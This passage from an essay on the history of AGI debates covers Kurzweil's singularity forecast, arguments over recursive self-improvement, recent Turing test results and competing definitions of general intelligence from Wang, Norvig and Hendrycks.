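The inventor Ray Kurzweil was much more optimistic than any of these researchers. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029, largely because scientists would by then understand the brain well enough to copy how it works. He expected the machines to then improve themselves faster and faster, and he used the term "singularity" for the point at which this would transform human life.

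Drew McDermott, the Yale researcher who had warned of an AI winter in 1984, criticised Kurzweil's book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). Among other things, he argued against the idea that an AI could reach a singularity by repeatedly improving itself. Goertzel replied in the same journal, in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* (2007), that McDermott's arguments were unconvincing. But he thought Kurzweil had described only one plausible future. In his alternative, human-level AI would come first from programs that didn't resemble people and operated in virtual worlds.

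Whether repeated self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on how hard each step is compared with the last. Suppose the first round of improvement takes a year. If each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds will take less than two years in total. If each round takes 10 per cent longer because the easy improvements come first, ten rounds take about 16 years and there is no explosion. In 2007 nobody had measured this, so McDermott and Goertzel had to argue from general principles.

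By 2026, AI systems had gained broad competence through training on text, without the copy of the brain that Kurzweil expected and with little use of the virtual worlds that Goertzel favored. The question of self-improvement is still open. AI systems now write much of the software that laboratories use to develop newer systems, so part of the self-improvement cycle exists. But people still direct the work, and no runaway improvement has followed so far.

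Kurzweil's predicted date has proved more accurate than his predicted method. In July 2006 he told a meeting of AAAI's fellows that machines capable of passing the Turing test would exist within 25 years, according to notes in Chao and Aggarwal's *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006). In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human-like character, the judges chose it as the human 73 per cent of the time. This was far above the 30 per cent Turing had predicted, and it came six years before Kurzweil's deadline. Kurzweil also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a much harder version of the test, with interviews lasting hours, by 2029.

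### Facts, definitions and evidence

These researchers disagreed little about what specific programs could do. Menzies knew that Deep Blue could only play chess, and Minsky knew that expert systems were useful. Their main factual dispute was over how much serious work anyone had done on general intelligence. Minsky said none, Pennachin and Goertzel said a little, and Dreyfus treated decades of symbolic AI as a failed attempt at it. None of them gave figures for the people or money involved.

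The larger disagreement was over what to call progress. Yann LeCun's digit-reading network of 1998 is a useful test case. None of the standards below comes with a verdict on this network, but each points fairly clearly to one:

| Whose standard | What would count as progress | Does the digit reader count? |
|---|---|---|
| Menzies | reliable, useful work | yes |
| Nilsson | a tool that a general program could use | yes |
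| Wang | learning more widely and more quickly | a little, because it learned from examples, but only about digits |
| Minsky | common sense, or skill outside one task | no |
| Dreyfus | finding what matters in an unforeseen situation | no |

None of these standards measures what turned out to matter most about the network, that its training method would also work on much larger networks and very different tasks. Wang's comes closest, but he applied it to individual systems. The finished digit reader could learn very little else, but LeCun's method of training it could be reused almost anywhere. Judging each program separately therefore made the period's progress look smaller than it was.

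The participants also drew different conclusions from the failure to build a general machine. Minsky and Lenat saw it mostly as a reason to try harder, while Dreyfus took it as evidence that symbolic AI could not work. The failure was stronger evidence against symbolic AI, which had absorbed much of the field's talent for decades, than against machine learning, which researchers had hardly tried with large networks and large amounts of data.

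### Whether present systems are generally intelligent

The argument over definitions continues. In the February 2026 version of his online introduction to AGI, Wang lists several meanings of "general". Under one, a general system can solve every problem people can solve. Wang thinks this meaning leads many people to see language models as the right path to AGI. Another, which he uses for NARS, requires only that a system can try to solve any problem someone can describe to it, even if it often fails. Since researchers haven't agreed on a meaning or a measure, he regards any announcement that AGI has arrived as a personal opinion.

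Peter Norvig, whom Goertzel had met at Google, is among those who think artificial general intelligence has arrived. In 2023 he and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, also of Google, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the leading language models already had the most important parts of it. They compared the models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and hard to use but is now widely recognised as an early general-purpose machine. They based their argument on the range of subjects, tasks and languages the models can handle, including tasks the developers had not planned for.

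Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They defined AGI as matching the range and skill of a well-educated adult, which they measured through ten abilities worth 10 per cent each. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so its score no longer shows how close the best models are to this standard.

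The zero for memory is closely related to Wang's old distinction between what a system can do and what it can learn to do. A language model learns an enormous amount in training, but its weights don't change in ordinary use. Developers can give it a searchable record of earlier work to use. The case for calling present systems general is much stronger if this counts as learning than if the system itself must keep adapting, as Wang wants.
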